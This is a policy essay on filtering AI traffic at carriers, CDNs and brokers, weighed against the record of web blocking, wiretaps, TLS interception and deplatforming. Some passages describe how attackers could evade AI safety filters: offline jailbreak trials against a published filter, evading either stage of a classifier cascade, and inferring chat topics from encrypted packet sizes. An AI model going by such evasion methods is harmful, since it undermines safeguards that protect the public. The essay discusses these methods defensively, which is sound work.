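The AEGIS enclave had three gigabytes of memory and the equivalent of one processor core, which is too little for some safety filters. Llama Guard 3 8B, the classifier Cloudflare uses, needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so running it would require a much larger enclave or a second sealed computer. A list of forbidden text patterns would fit easily. Putting more code in the enclave also means more to review. By the same count, the closest open-source alternative to AEGIS, which does more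 of the broker's work inside its enclave, has 10,434 lines of code, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS.

Filters also need frequent updates as people discover new jailbreaks, and every change to the enclave's code changes its hash, so customers would have to check it again. The broker could avoid this by loading the rules from outside the enclave, but then it could add a rule about elections without anyone noticing. It would be better to record every version of the rules in the public log. Customers could then see what the filter blocked and when that changed, which they can't do with most commercial filters.

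Attackers could also run a published filter on their own computers and try thousands of jailbreaks without leaving a record of blocked prompts. If the broker published only a hash of the rules, customers could tell that the rules had changed but not whether the filter now covered political speech.

AEGIS gives its proof to the customer, but a customer looking for a nerve agent recipe would choose a broker without a filter. The developer has more reason to want proof, and could in principle accept resold traffic only from brokers whose processors prove that an approved filter is running. Like signatures, this would require the developer's cooperation. It would also require some way to stop brokers from posing as ordinary customers, as the resellers of Claude allegedly did.

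A broker that can't read prompts or replies can still do some useful checking, because its operator knows who its customers are. The operator could notice hundreds of accounts that share a payment method and send synchronised requests, which is part of how Anthropic says it recognised DeepSeek's accounts. Xie and colleagues warn that an operator might also reconstruct parts of a reply from the sizes and timing it still sees, but these are a poor basis for blocking a recipe.

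## The record of web blocking by internet providers

Governments have often turned to internet providers, which are carriers, to block certain websites. Providers in several countries have done so for over twenty years, and researchers and courts have measured some of the results.

### Three methods of blocking

To open a web page, a browser looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that gives the numerical IP address of the site's server. The browser then connects to that address and requests the page. A provider can interfere with the lookup, the connection or the request. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* compares the cost and precision of these three methods.

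Blocking by address means discarding all traffic to a listed IP address. This is cheap, but it also blocks any other websites that share the address. Clayton cites a 2003 survey by Edelman, which found that 69.8% of .com, .org and .net sites shared an address with at least 50 others.

A provider can block a domain name by having its DNS server give a false answer or none. This is also cheap and spares unrelated sites on the same server, but it blocks every page under the name. Blocking one personal site on GeoCities this way would have blocked about three million others. Providers also make mistakes. When a German regional government ordered them to block far-right websites, 16 of the 27 providers in one study broke email for some of the domains.

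The third method uses a proxy, a server that reads each request and compares the full web address with a list. It can block a single image without blocking the rest of the site. But all customers' web traffic has to pass through the proxy, so the provider must buy enough equipment to handle that traffic, plus spares in case of failure.

| Method | What it blocks | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
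| By address | Every site at an IP address | Low | Unrelated sites often share the address |
| By domain name | Every page under a name | Low | Innocent pages share the name, and users can switch to another DNS server |
| By full web address, through a proxy | One page or image | High | The proxy has to read the request |

The last weakness mattered little in 2004, when most web requests were unencrypted. Most requests are now encrypted with TLS, so a carrier that can't decrypt the traffic can use only the two less precise methods.

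### Pennsylvania, 2002 to 2004

In 2002, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to cut off access to child sexual abuse images when the state's attorney general notified them. Stanford CIS's *Secret Pennsylvania ISP Blocking Struck Down* explains that the attorney general could seek court orders but instead sent providers letters pressing them to act without one. Most complied by blocking IP addresses.

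Two civil liberties groups and a small internet provider sued. Federal judge Jan DuBois struck the law down in September 2004 after a 13-day trial. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the court found that providers had blocked more than a million innocent websites to block fewer than 400 targeted ones.

The state argued that it wasn't to blame for the blocking of lawful speech, because the law let providers choose how to block. DuBois rejected this argument because every practical method blocked a great deal of lawful speech, which made the state as responsible as if it had written those methods into the law. An American law that required CDNs to filter AI traffic by any means they liked might face the same objection.

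Clayton notes that a block also stayed in place after a site had removed the illegal images, so it suppressed whatever the site published next. The state had no evidence that the blocks had reduced child abuse. DuBois accepted that making the images harder to reach might reduce the incentive to produce them, but held that this could not justify suppressing so much lawful speech. The law failed even the less demanding of the two constitutional tests that might have applied, according to the opinion as quoted in JURIST's *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert [PA]* (2004).

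### Cleanfeed

BT, one of Britain's largest internet providers, tried to make blocking cheap and precise. Its Cleanfeed system began operating in June 2004 and used a list from the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that runs the UK's hotline for reporting child abuse images. The foundation inspects each page before listing it. It had found that some countries removed illegal images promptly, but others left them online for a long time.

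Clayton pieced together how Cleanfeed worked from several accounts, since BT had not published the design:

1. The system looked up the IP address of every site on the list.
2. A first stage checked the destination address of all customers' web traffic and let most of it straight through.
3. Traffic to a listed address went to a proxy instead.
4. The proxy compared the full web address with the list. If it matched, the customer saw a "page unavailable" error. Otherwise, the proxy fetched the page as usual.

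BT's Cleanfeed sent traffic for suspect addresses to a proxy, which blocked only requests for listed URLs, so an innocent site that shared an address with an illegal one still loaded. The proxy handled only a small share of traffic, so BT could use inexpensive equipment. Anthropic's and Google's cascades similarly save money by sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. They also share a weakness that Clayton identified in Cleanfeed, which is that an attacker can evade the whole system by getting past either stage.

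Customers could evade Cleanfeed by sending their traffic through an outside service, and a website could move to a new address before BT updated its records. The system also relied on information from the blocked sites. Clayton describes how the owner of an illegal site could exploit this to make Cleanfeed block an innocent site.

Customers could also work out which addresses were on Cleanfeed's list, because they could detect that it treated traffic to those addresses differently. Clayton tested 256 addresses at one hosting company and found 17 that BT was redirecting. He linked nine of them to 91 websites, which he did not visit. Someone could therefore use the filter to find the illegal images it was meant to block. Another provider, Brightview, announced that it had fixed the same flaw in its own filter, but Clayton found that his method still worked with a small change.

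Clayton couldn't legally test the evasion techniques, because a successful test would have meant downloading illegal images. A harmless test page could have been added to the list, but he was refused permission. He concluded that nobody can judge how well a blocking system works until it comes under serious attack. Developers of AI filters have an advantage because they can pay red-teamers to attack the filter and keep any dangerous answers private.

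These criticisms mostly concern people determined to get around the block. BT also wanted to prevent accidental access, and people who click on a bad link by mistake aren't using any of these techniques. Cleanfeed probably protected them fairly well, although Clayton did not measure how many it protected.

### Household filters in the UK

Household filters cover a much wider range of material, most of it legal. In 2013, the British government persuaded internet providers to ask every customer whether they wanted one. Between 6% and 36% said yes, depending on the provider. Mobile companies, whose customers include children, generally turned filters on by default and required proof of age to turn them off.

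Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers’ Web Filters*, tested eight of these filters at their default settings. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group where King worked, had bought a connection from each company and used software to request websites through it. The data covered about 6.3 million requests. To decide which pages each filter should have blocked, Rowe and King matched the company's description of its filter to categories in DMOZ, a volunteer-compiled directory of websites.

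| Filter | Target pages missed | Innocent pages blocked | Innocent share of all blocked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 38% | 0.6% | 58% |
| Sky | 76% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TalkTalk | 82% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Virgin Media | 49% | 0.2% | 89% |
| EE | 36% | 0.2% | 72% |
| O2 | 30% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Three | 37% | 0.4% | 82% |
| Vodafone | 43% | 0.3% | 92% |

According to the paper's abstract, the filters wrongly blocked 2 to 6% of pages. The rates in its detailed results are 0.002 to 0.006, or 0.2 to 0.6%, so the decimal point in the abstract appears to be misplaced.

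Even at these low rates, more than half of the pages each filter blocked were innocent, because the tests included far more innocent pages than targets. But the last column probably overstates the problem, because DMOZ had no category for hate or self-harm, which four of the filters were supposed to cover. A filter that correctly blocked a self-harm page could therefore be marked wrong.

Some of the mistakes were clear. BT blocked a site that helped gay, bisexual and transgender people stop smoking, apparently because it discussed tobacco. Sky and O2 blocked a support site for men who had suffered abuse. Corrections were also slow: wrongly blocked pages usually stayed blocked for more than about 45 days, and many at Vodafone stayed blocked for about five months. These timings are rough because the software retested each page only about every 45 days.

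However, six of the eight filters caught more than half of the pages they were meant to block. A child who stumbled on such a page behind one of those six filters would probably have seen a block notice instead. This is the best evidence here that blocking reduces accidental exposure, though Rowe and King tested whether pages were blocked, not what children saw.

Families could also install a filter on their own computer. Rowe and King cite a 2007 study by Stark in which such filters missed 6 to 43% of target pages and wrongly blocked 0.4 to 21% of innocent ones. The two studies used different pages and dates, so they don't show that filters work better on a home computer than at the provider. But a family can correct a home filter's mistakes without the provider's help.

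### Piracy Shield

Italy passed the law behind Piracy Shield, an online blocking platform, in 2023 to stop illegal streams of live football. A rights holder, such as a football league, enters an IP address or domain name on the platform, along with evidence of piracy. Internet providers must then block it within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, checks the claim first. The deadline is short because blocking a stream after the match has ended is useless.

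In February 2024, the system mistakenly blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. There was no procedure at the time for getting a site unblocked. A change to the law in October 2024 gave AGCOM up to five days to respond to a site owner's request.

That same month, a rights holder submitted for blocking a Google domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues report in *90th Minute* that the block lasted several hours and still had effects the next day. Cloudflare's Nemeroff and Terrell write in *Standing up for the open Internet* that Drive was unavailable for over 12 hours. Figures from a trade association's letter, quoted in Brodkin's *Cloudflare defies Italy’s Piracy Shield, won’t block websites on 1.1.1.1 DNS* (2026), are consistent with both accounts. According to the letter, all Italian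 users lost access for three hours, and after 12 hours, 13.5% were still blocked by IP address and 3% by domain name.

### What the Twente researchers measured

AGCOM keeps the list of blocked addresses secret. Prado's *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* reports that AGCOM refused every one of the public's repeated requests for it. Sommese and colleagues, most of them at the University of Twente, used a leaked copy and checked its entries against two websites where anyone can look up a single address or name. By June 2025, the list contained 10,918 IP addresses and about 42,700 domain names. Providers had since unblocked more than half of the domain names but only 1.4% of the IP addresses.

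The team then searched internet records for other sites that depended on the blocked addresses. They found 7,114 domain names that Piracy Shield had never targeted but was fully or partly blocking. They looked at each of the 1,931 that still had a working web server, and classed 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites. They couldn't classify the other 804.

Blocks on 131 IP addresses affected 508 of the 510 unrelated sites. Those sites included an Italian marketing company that was completely unreachable from within Italy. A car mechanic, an accountant and a convent were only partly affected, because Piracy Shield had blocked one of the two DNS servers they relied on. Many of the 510 sites probably had an address that had previously been used for piracy, because hosting companies give old addresses to new customers and Piracy Shield's blocks rarely expire. Disruption to all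 the unrelated domains lasted about 320 days on average.

A Portuguese hosting company had rented an IP address on Piracy Shield's blocklist. It noticed that email to its Italian customers was failing and asked for a new address, but never learned the cause. Piracy Shield also blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to display its own notice that a site had been blocked.

Of 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could track, 61% later pointed to at least one IP address that wasn't on the list. This doesn't prove that the sites were evading the blocks, because websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. A provider that blocked the domain name would also still stop customers who used the provider's DNS server. About half of the blocked IP addresses no longer responded. The blocks may have driven some pirates out of business, or the pirates may have moved elsewhere.

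The study didn't count viewers, but Sommese and colleagues cite earlier Dutch research that did. It found that a court-ordered block of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no effect on the share of the Dutch population using it. Neither result rules out that blocking can work, but people who want a particular site are much harder to stop than people who reach it by accident.

Sommese and colleagues want Italy to stop blocking by IP address, limit other blocks to the duration of a match and publish the list. They point to France, where the regulator checks each claim, blocks have a time limit and there have been few complaints of overblocking. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocks, which may show how much the checks contributed to that success.

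### The regulator's defence and the Cloudflare fine

AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio has called the blocks "targeted and proportionate". He told Il Sole 24 Ore that about 60,000 blocking orders had led to only two complaints, one of which AGCOM rejected. The other ended with a penalty for someone involved in piracy. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the blocks are accurate. The owner of a wrongly blocked site may not know that Piracy Shield is responsible, as the Portuguese company's experience shows, and a foreign business may never notice that it has lost its Italian visitors. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that another AGCOM commissioner has disputed the official figures.

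The October 2024 change to the law extended Piracy Shield beyond internet providers to DNS services and VPNs (services that route a user's traffic through another network), wherever they are based. In March 2025, AGCOM extended it beyond football to films and television series. By October 2026, it had blocked over 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

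In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare, which runs a CDN and a free public DNS service called 1.1.1.1, to block the listed names and addresses. Cloudflare refused and, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*, said filtering the DNS service would be impossible without slowing it down. AGCOM disagreed, said Cloudflare wasn't necessarily a neutral intermediary, and fined it €14.2 million.

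Nemeroff and Terrell argue that AGCOM wrongly based the fine on Cloudflare's worldwide revenue. They say Italian law caps such fines at 2% of a company's revenue in Italy, which would have limited this one to about €140,000. They also object that private companies decide what to block without a judge. An Italian court had ordered AGCOM to show Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders, but AGCOM offered only to let Cloudflare inspect some of the records, under supervision, at its office in Naples.

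In the summer of 2026, a regional court in Lazio dismissed Cloudflare's challenges to the order and the fine. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports that Cloudflare will appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. For now, the ruling means a European country can require a foreign CDN company to block content at the request of private businesses.

### From web pages to AI replies

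To block a web page, someone at the Internet Watch Foundation inspects it and adds its address to a list, and from then on a computer only has to recognise the address. A model's reply doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and the next user may get the same content in different words, so an AI filter has to judge each reply as it appears. Cleanfeed's precision is therefore weak evidence of how precise an AI filter would be.

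The household filters are a closer comparison because they sort material into broad categories such as drugs and violence. Their accuracy generally fell over the months of the study. Rowe and King think this happened because people began submitting obscure sites that the filter companies had not categorised. Nearly every text that reaches an AI filter is likewise uncategorised, but modern classifiers analyse the text itself, so the error rates from 2015 don't apply to them.

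A carrier could still block an entire AI service by its domain name or IP address. The main advantage is that the host doesn't have to cooperate, which is why the Internet Watch Foundation's list was useful against sites that foreign authorities had left online. Blocking might also be the only way to act against a foreign host that offers a dangerous model and ignores complaints. But it would block the student's question about bleach and ammonia along with requests for nerve agents. If the service sat behind a CDN, blocking its IP address could also block thousands of unrelated websites. The host could get around a block on its domain name by registering a new one the same day.

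The case for secrecy is weaker for an AI filter than it was for Cleanfeed, whose list was in effect a directory of illegal images. Publishing the categories an AI filter blocks wouldn't give anyone harmful instructions, though publishing its detailed rules would still help attackers practise evading it.

Wrongly blocked AI users, such as the student, would at least see an error straight away, while the Italian marketing company might go months without learning why nobody in Italy could visit its website. But a five-day appeal would not help a student who had just mixed the two chemicals. An app builder could be worse off if a CDN or broker silently filtered some of its traffic, because it might replace a working part without finding the cause, as the Portuguese company did.

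## The record of lawful intercept and traffic inspection

Many governments also require carriers to have equipment that can copy a customer's calls and messages for the police. Because this equipment has access to what people say, it resembles a network safety filter more closely than a list of banned websites does. Unknown intruders took over such equipment in Greece, and in the United States, intruders copied data that police had requested under court orders.

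### What a wiretap law requires

The main American law is the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA. When the government has a court order or other lawful authority to tap a subscriber, the carrier's equipment must be able to:

- isolate that subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without intercepting anyone else's;
- identify whom the subscriber communicated with, where the carrier can reasonably find this out;
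- deliver both to the government at a place away from the carrier's premises; and
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other people's communications.

CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in activating each tap inside the carrier's switching premises. It does not let police dictate how a carrier designs its network. It also exempts "information services", which it defines broadly enough that a chatbot would probably qualify.

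The FCC, which regulates American carriers, extended the law to broadband and internet phone providers in 2005. A carrier can hire an outside company to carry out its taps, but remains responsible for them.

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how police wiretaps work on telephone exchanges made by Ericsson. The police bring a warrant to the phone company, and an employee enters the target's number in a management program. When the target makes a call, the exchange copies the conversation to a line the police use. An auditor can compare the management program's list of taps that staff have requested with the exchange's list of taps that are running.

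A wiretap copies the traffic of named people without changing it. A safety filter has to read everyone's prompts, because nobody knows in advance who will ask for a nerve agent recipe. It must also be able to block or change messages. Anyone who took over a carrier's filter could therefore read and alter far more than someone who took over its wiretaps.

### Athens, 2004 to 2005

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece upgraded its exchanges to a version of Ericsson's software that included the copying function. Vodafone had not bought the management program, so its exchanges could tap calls but its staff had no list of authorised taps to check against.

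In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three of the exchanges. It altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code on an exchange, so that the copying function would run without the management program. According to the Greek government's account, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, the software targeted more than 100 state officials, including the prime minister, and diverted their calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis add that the targets included peace activists and members of civil rights organisations.

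The intruders hid the list of tapped numbers in a part of memory that was invisible to the rest of the exchange. They could also switch off the exchange's log by typing six spaces after a harmless command. But an update they made in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of rogue code.

Vodafone removed the software within days of learning about it, which almost certainly warned the intruders before anyone could trace their phones. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, and Vodafone later wiped other access records during an upgrade. Investigators never established who was responsible. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. The company called the fine "illegal, unfair and totally groundless", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

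CALEA's rule that an employee must help activate each tap would not have stopped the rogue software, which started taps without any employee. The intruders still needed rare expertise in Ericsson's software, but they didn't have to build a copying system. They attacked the exchanges because mobile calls, though encrypted over the air, were readable inside the network. A CDN or API broker is in a similar position because encryption ends there too.

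### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, it emerged that Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest American carriers. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some of the data that police had requested under court orders, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. Chinese officials denied the allegations, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

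Fortune (2024) reported that officials had come to think the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, though the theft of court-order data had suggested that they wanted to know whom American spy agencies were watching. A joint advisory from CISA (2025) and foreign partners describes overlapping attacks on networks worldwide.

The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) says the Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least eight American companies and used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, puts the number at nine or more. None of these official accounts says that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems. Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence against built-in taps than the Greek case. It shows that data collected for the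 police is worth stealing, but the hackers might well have broken in even if CALEA had never existed.

In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA required US carriers to secure their networks against all illegal interception, and that they were unlikely to do so without basic steps such as changing default passwords. In November 2025, after a change of administration, it withdrew the ruling. It said the law required carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in one part of the network, not to manage every part in a particular way, and that carriers had since agreed to improve their security voluntarily. A dissenting statement called the decision "a hope and a dream". Carriers must still maintain a wiretap system, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as requiring them to secure the network around it. A law that required AI filters could leave the same gap unless it included its own security rules.

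Secrecy can also delay repairs. Gallagher reports that CISA commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, then withheld it for four years. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained it through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. His claim is uncertain because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old phone protocol that was one of the study's main concerns.

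### The argument over built-in access

Governments argue that a warrant is useless if nobody can carry it out. According to the FCC, Congress passed CALEA because rapid changes in technology threatened to end wiretaps that judges had approved. Supporters can also point out that the law covers named targets and that it added a function to systems whose operators could already listen to calls.

Security researchers reply that a way in for the police also works for anyone else who gains control of it. Schneier (2007), in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, described the abuse of the Greek police system as unsurprising. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argues more fully that building government access into encrypted systems makes them more complicated, and so harder to secure, and creates a store of keys that attackers will try to steal.

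The researchers' reply applies more strongly to a carrier's AI filter than to a 1990s wiretap. A carrier today can't read a customer's conversation with a chatbot, so a law requiring it to do so would expose text that is now protected at that point in the network. A CDN or gateway can already read the text, so a filter there would add less risk.

### What a carrier would need to read AI traffic

A carrier could read prompts by breaking into the TLS connection with a certificate of its own:

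1. The customer installs the carrier's root certificate, which tells the device to trust any certificate the carrier signs.
2. When the student's tutoring app tries to connect to its server, the carrier's proxy answers instead, using a certificate it has made in the server's name.
3. The app accepts the certificate and sends its question, which the proxy decrypts and checks.
4. If the question passes, the proxy sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

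Many employers install their own certificate on office computers so that a proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic. In 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government certificate, and Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it. App developers can also make their apps accept only certain certificates, and those apps stop working behind such a proxy.

Interception also makes connections less secure, because the browser can no longer check the connection between the proxy and the website. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) found interception in 4 to 11% of connections, depending on where it was measured, by looking for connections whose technical details didn't match the browser named in the request. Among intercepted connections, 97% of those to Firefox's update servers became less secure, as did 54% of those to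 Cloudflare and 32% of those to a group of shopping sites. The study is older than the current version of TLS, so today's products may do better.

Mistakes with certificates can affect many people at once. Lenovo sold laptops with advertising software called Superfish, which intercepted connections using the same private key on every machine. Anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could impersonate websites to the others. A carrier's key would be at least as valuable to an attacker, because it could expose all of that carrier's customers.

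The ownership of carriers would also matter more, because a carrier that holds a decryption key learns much more than one that handles only encrypted traffic. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese state-owned carriers were still deeply embedded in the American internet long after regulators had judged them vulnerable to Chinese government control.

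CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Neither is true when a customer uses a chatbot over TLS, so CALEA doesn't require the carrier to decrypt that traffic.

The alternative is software on the phone or computer that reads a prompt before the device encrypts it. This leaves TLS intact, and a school could reasonably install such software on its own laptops. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can remove the software or use another device.

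### Guessing the topic instead

A carrier could guess what people are discussing from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without decrypting them, as McDonald and Bar Or did in the Whisper Leak study. On their test data, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. But when they projected the results to real traffic, avoiding false alarms meant missing most of the target conversations.

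The two results differ so much because the target topic was common in the test data and would be rare in real traffic. Suppose a carrier handles a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The classifier would flag 95 conversations correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so more than 99% of the conversations it blocked would be about something else.

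Even a perfect guess at a conversation's topic would be a poor reason to block it, because a law student or bank employee might legitimately ask about money laundering.

AI companies are also removing the patterns that such guesses depend on. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply to disguise its size, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft judged that, with its fix, the attack was no longer a practical risk. The study also tested sending several words at once and inserting fake packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A carrier's filter that relied on these patterns would become less accurate as chatbots became more private.

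### Stored conversations

The Greek case shows that a point where traffic must be readable can become a target, but two break-ins at phone companies aren't enough to estimate how often intruders would succeed against an AI filter. A developer that hosts its own model has to process readable prompts anyway, so filtering them there doesn't give another company access.

Storing the prompts adds a risk, however. Salt Typhoon stole call records, which carriers keep for their own purposes, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a list of phone numbers. Under Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models, an intruder who broke into the store could take a month of past conversations at once, whereas an intruder at a filter that stored nothing would get only what passed through during the break-in.

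Deleting everything would make intruders harder to identify, since missing logs were one reason nobody identified those in Athens. The most useful logs there would have recorded who entered the exchanges and what they changed, not what customers said. Whoever runs an AI filter could keep records of changes to its software and settings for a long time while deleting most conversations quickly.

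## Decisions to cut off sites and AI services

The intruders in Athens had no right to use the phone network's taps. A company or government that legitimately controls a safety filter can also do harm with it by blocking more than it should. Cases in which companies and governments cut off whole websites or AI services give some idea of how they might decide what to block.

### Cloudflare and three websites

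A controversial website may need a CDN to survive a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. A CDN that drops such a site can force it offline without deleting anything. Cloudflare, which operates a CDN, dropped three well-known sites between 2017 and 2022.

Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its sole discretion. In August 2017, it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. In an email to staff, which New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes, he said he'd simply "had enough" of the people behind the site. According to Fortune (2017), he also called the decision "arbitrary" and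 acknowledged that he had too much power over what could be online.

In his public statement, Prince argued that such decisions were dangerous. He thought that people should be able to know a system's rules before they use it, and that courts and legislators, not companies, had the legitimacy to restrict content. He also expected Cloudflare would now find it harder to refuse a government that wanted a site taken down.

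Two years later, Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board where the suspected gunman in the El Paso shooting had apparently posted a statement just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince conceded that the board might not have broken the letter of the law, but called it "lawless by design". He still doubted that a CDN should make such decisions, partly because visitors to a website don't see the CDN and can't hold it to a consistent policy.

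By August 2022, Cloudflare had concluded that it shouldn't have the power to end a site's protection. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared doing so to a fire department refusing to help people of bad character. They reported that after both earlier removals, authoritarian governments had made far more attempts to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justification. They gave no figures, but this is direct testimony that one removal can lead to demands for others.

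Three days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns, especially against transgender people. Fortune (2022) called it an about-face. Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer whom the forum had targeted, had been leading a public campaign to have it removed. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Cloudflare denied that the campaign was the direct reason and cited an "immediate threat to human life" that was growing faster than the police could respond. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) think the companies involved did give in to public pressure.

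None of Cloudflare's three announcements mentions an appeal. Initial Charge's *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022) quotes what appears to be a reply from the forum's owner, who complained that he had received only a vague suspension notice. The blogger couldn't tell from Cloudflare's statement whether removing illegal posts would end the suspension.

### What happened to the sites

The Daily Stormer soon returned with help from a Cloudflare competitor, and by 2019 it was boasting of more readers than ever. It closed in 2026, almost nine years after Cloudflare dropped it.

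8chan was offline for about three months. CBS News' *8chan sputters back to life with new name* reports that it returned as 8kun, through providers based in Russia. Many of its old users didn't like the replacement. CREST's *After 8chan*, written about a year later, reports complaints about technical faults and missing boards. Its researchers had not seen any gunmen use 8kun to announce attacks, as three had used 8chan in 2019.

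The forum Kiwi Farms is the best-measured case of a site being cut off. Several DDoS protection companies dropped it after Cloudflare did, and some of the world's largest carriers stopped delivering its traffic. Vu and colleagues analysed about 10 million of its posts, as well as its web traffic, and found that activity and traffic both fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Some discussion moved to Telegram.

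The owner of Kiwi Farms then built his own protection against DDoS attacks. Yen (2025) notes in *Cutting a Hydra's Head* that during a major Cloudflare outage in November 2025, many people couldn't reach ChatGPT, but the forum stayed online.

These cases resemble web blocking, which has deterred casual users much more than determined ones. Halving a harassment forum's activity may still spare some of its victims. A similar drop in the number of people asking for nerve agent recipes would be less useful if those who remained were the most determined.

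### Cloudflare's view of who should moderate

*Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (Cloudflare, 2019) distinguished services that select content for their users, such as social networks and search engines, from basic infrastructure. Cloudflare expected the first group to moderate content and thought infrastructure should stay neutral unless outside decision-makers, such as courts, ruled otherwise. Under its current policy, *Our approach to abuse*, Cloudflare forwards most complaints to the website's operator and host, and removes only content it hosts itself.

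Cloudflare's reasoning is partly practical: a CDN can't delete a web page from someone else's server, and the page may remain available by another route. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a reply may exist only in transit to the user, and a CDN that blocks it stops that user from getting it. Cloudflare's other argument, that a CDN lacks the legitimacy to judge what people may read, applies equally to chatbots.

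The policy also suits Cloudflare's business, and the company admitted in 2019 that it might have been looking for this distinction. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and online crime, calls the policy troublesome and points to sellers of criminal services whose sites use Cloudflare. Cloudflare's reasoning implies that it should take more responsibility for the open-weight models it hosts, such as GLM-5.2, than for a chatbot that only uses its CDN.

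### Governments that blocked whole AI services

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, xAI's chatbot (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). People had been using it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on January 10 under a 2020 regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Malaysia followed a day later.

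The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator restored access to Grok on January 23, after X, the social network where many people use it, confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia waited until February 1. By then, X had promised in writing to follow the law and had restricted some of Grok's features, according to Republic World (2026). An Indonesian official warned that the ministry would test these claims and could suspend Grok again. Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026) adds that the Philippines had also banned Grok and then lifted the ban.

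The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia put pressure on Grok's developer, xAI, to improve its own filter. The Indonesian government did not have to build software that could recognise sexual images. Other governments were also pressing xAI, so the blocks may be only part of the reason for its changes. Every user in Malaysia lost access for 12 days, and every user in Indonesia for about three weeks, including people who had only used Grok for homework.

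Italy's data protection authority used similar pressure on OpenAI. At the end of March 2023, it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy failings and the lack of an age check. OpenAI itself made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025, the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had argued that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek had released its model's weights, so Italians could still run the model themselves or use it through another host.

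Vu and colleagues argue that under European human rights law, a takedown must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that removing a whole community because of one member's crime is unlikely to be proportionate. A government that blocked an AI service because a few people had misused it would face the same objection. A filter that blocks single replies is easier to defend as proportionate, but running it requires reading every conversation.

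### China's two kinds of control

China blocks many foreign AI services at the border of its network. Interim rules in force since August 2023 also make domestic companies responsible for what their public chatbots write. The rules forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. Carriers can enforce the block, but controlling individual replies requires access to the text or the model, which the chatbot companies already have.

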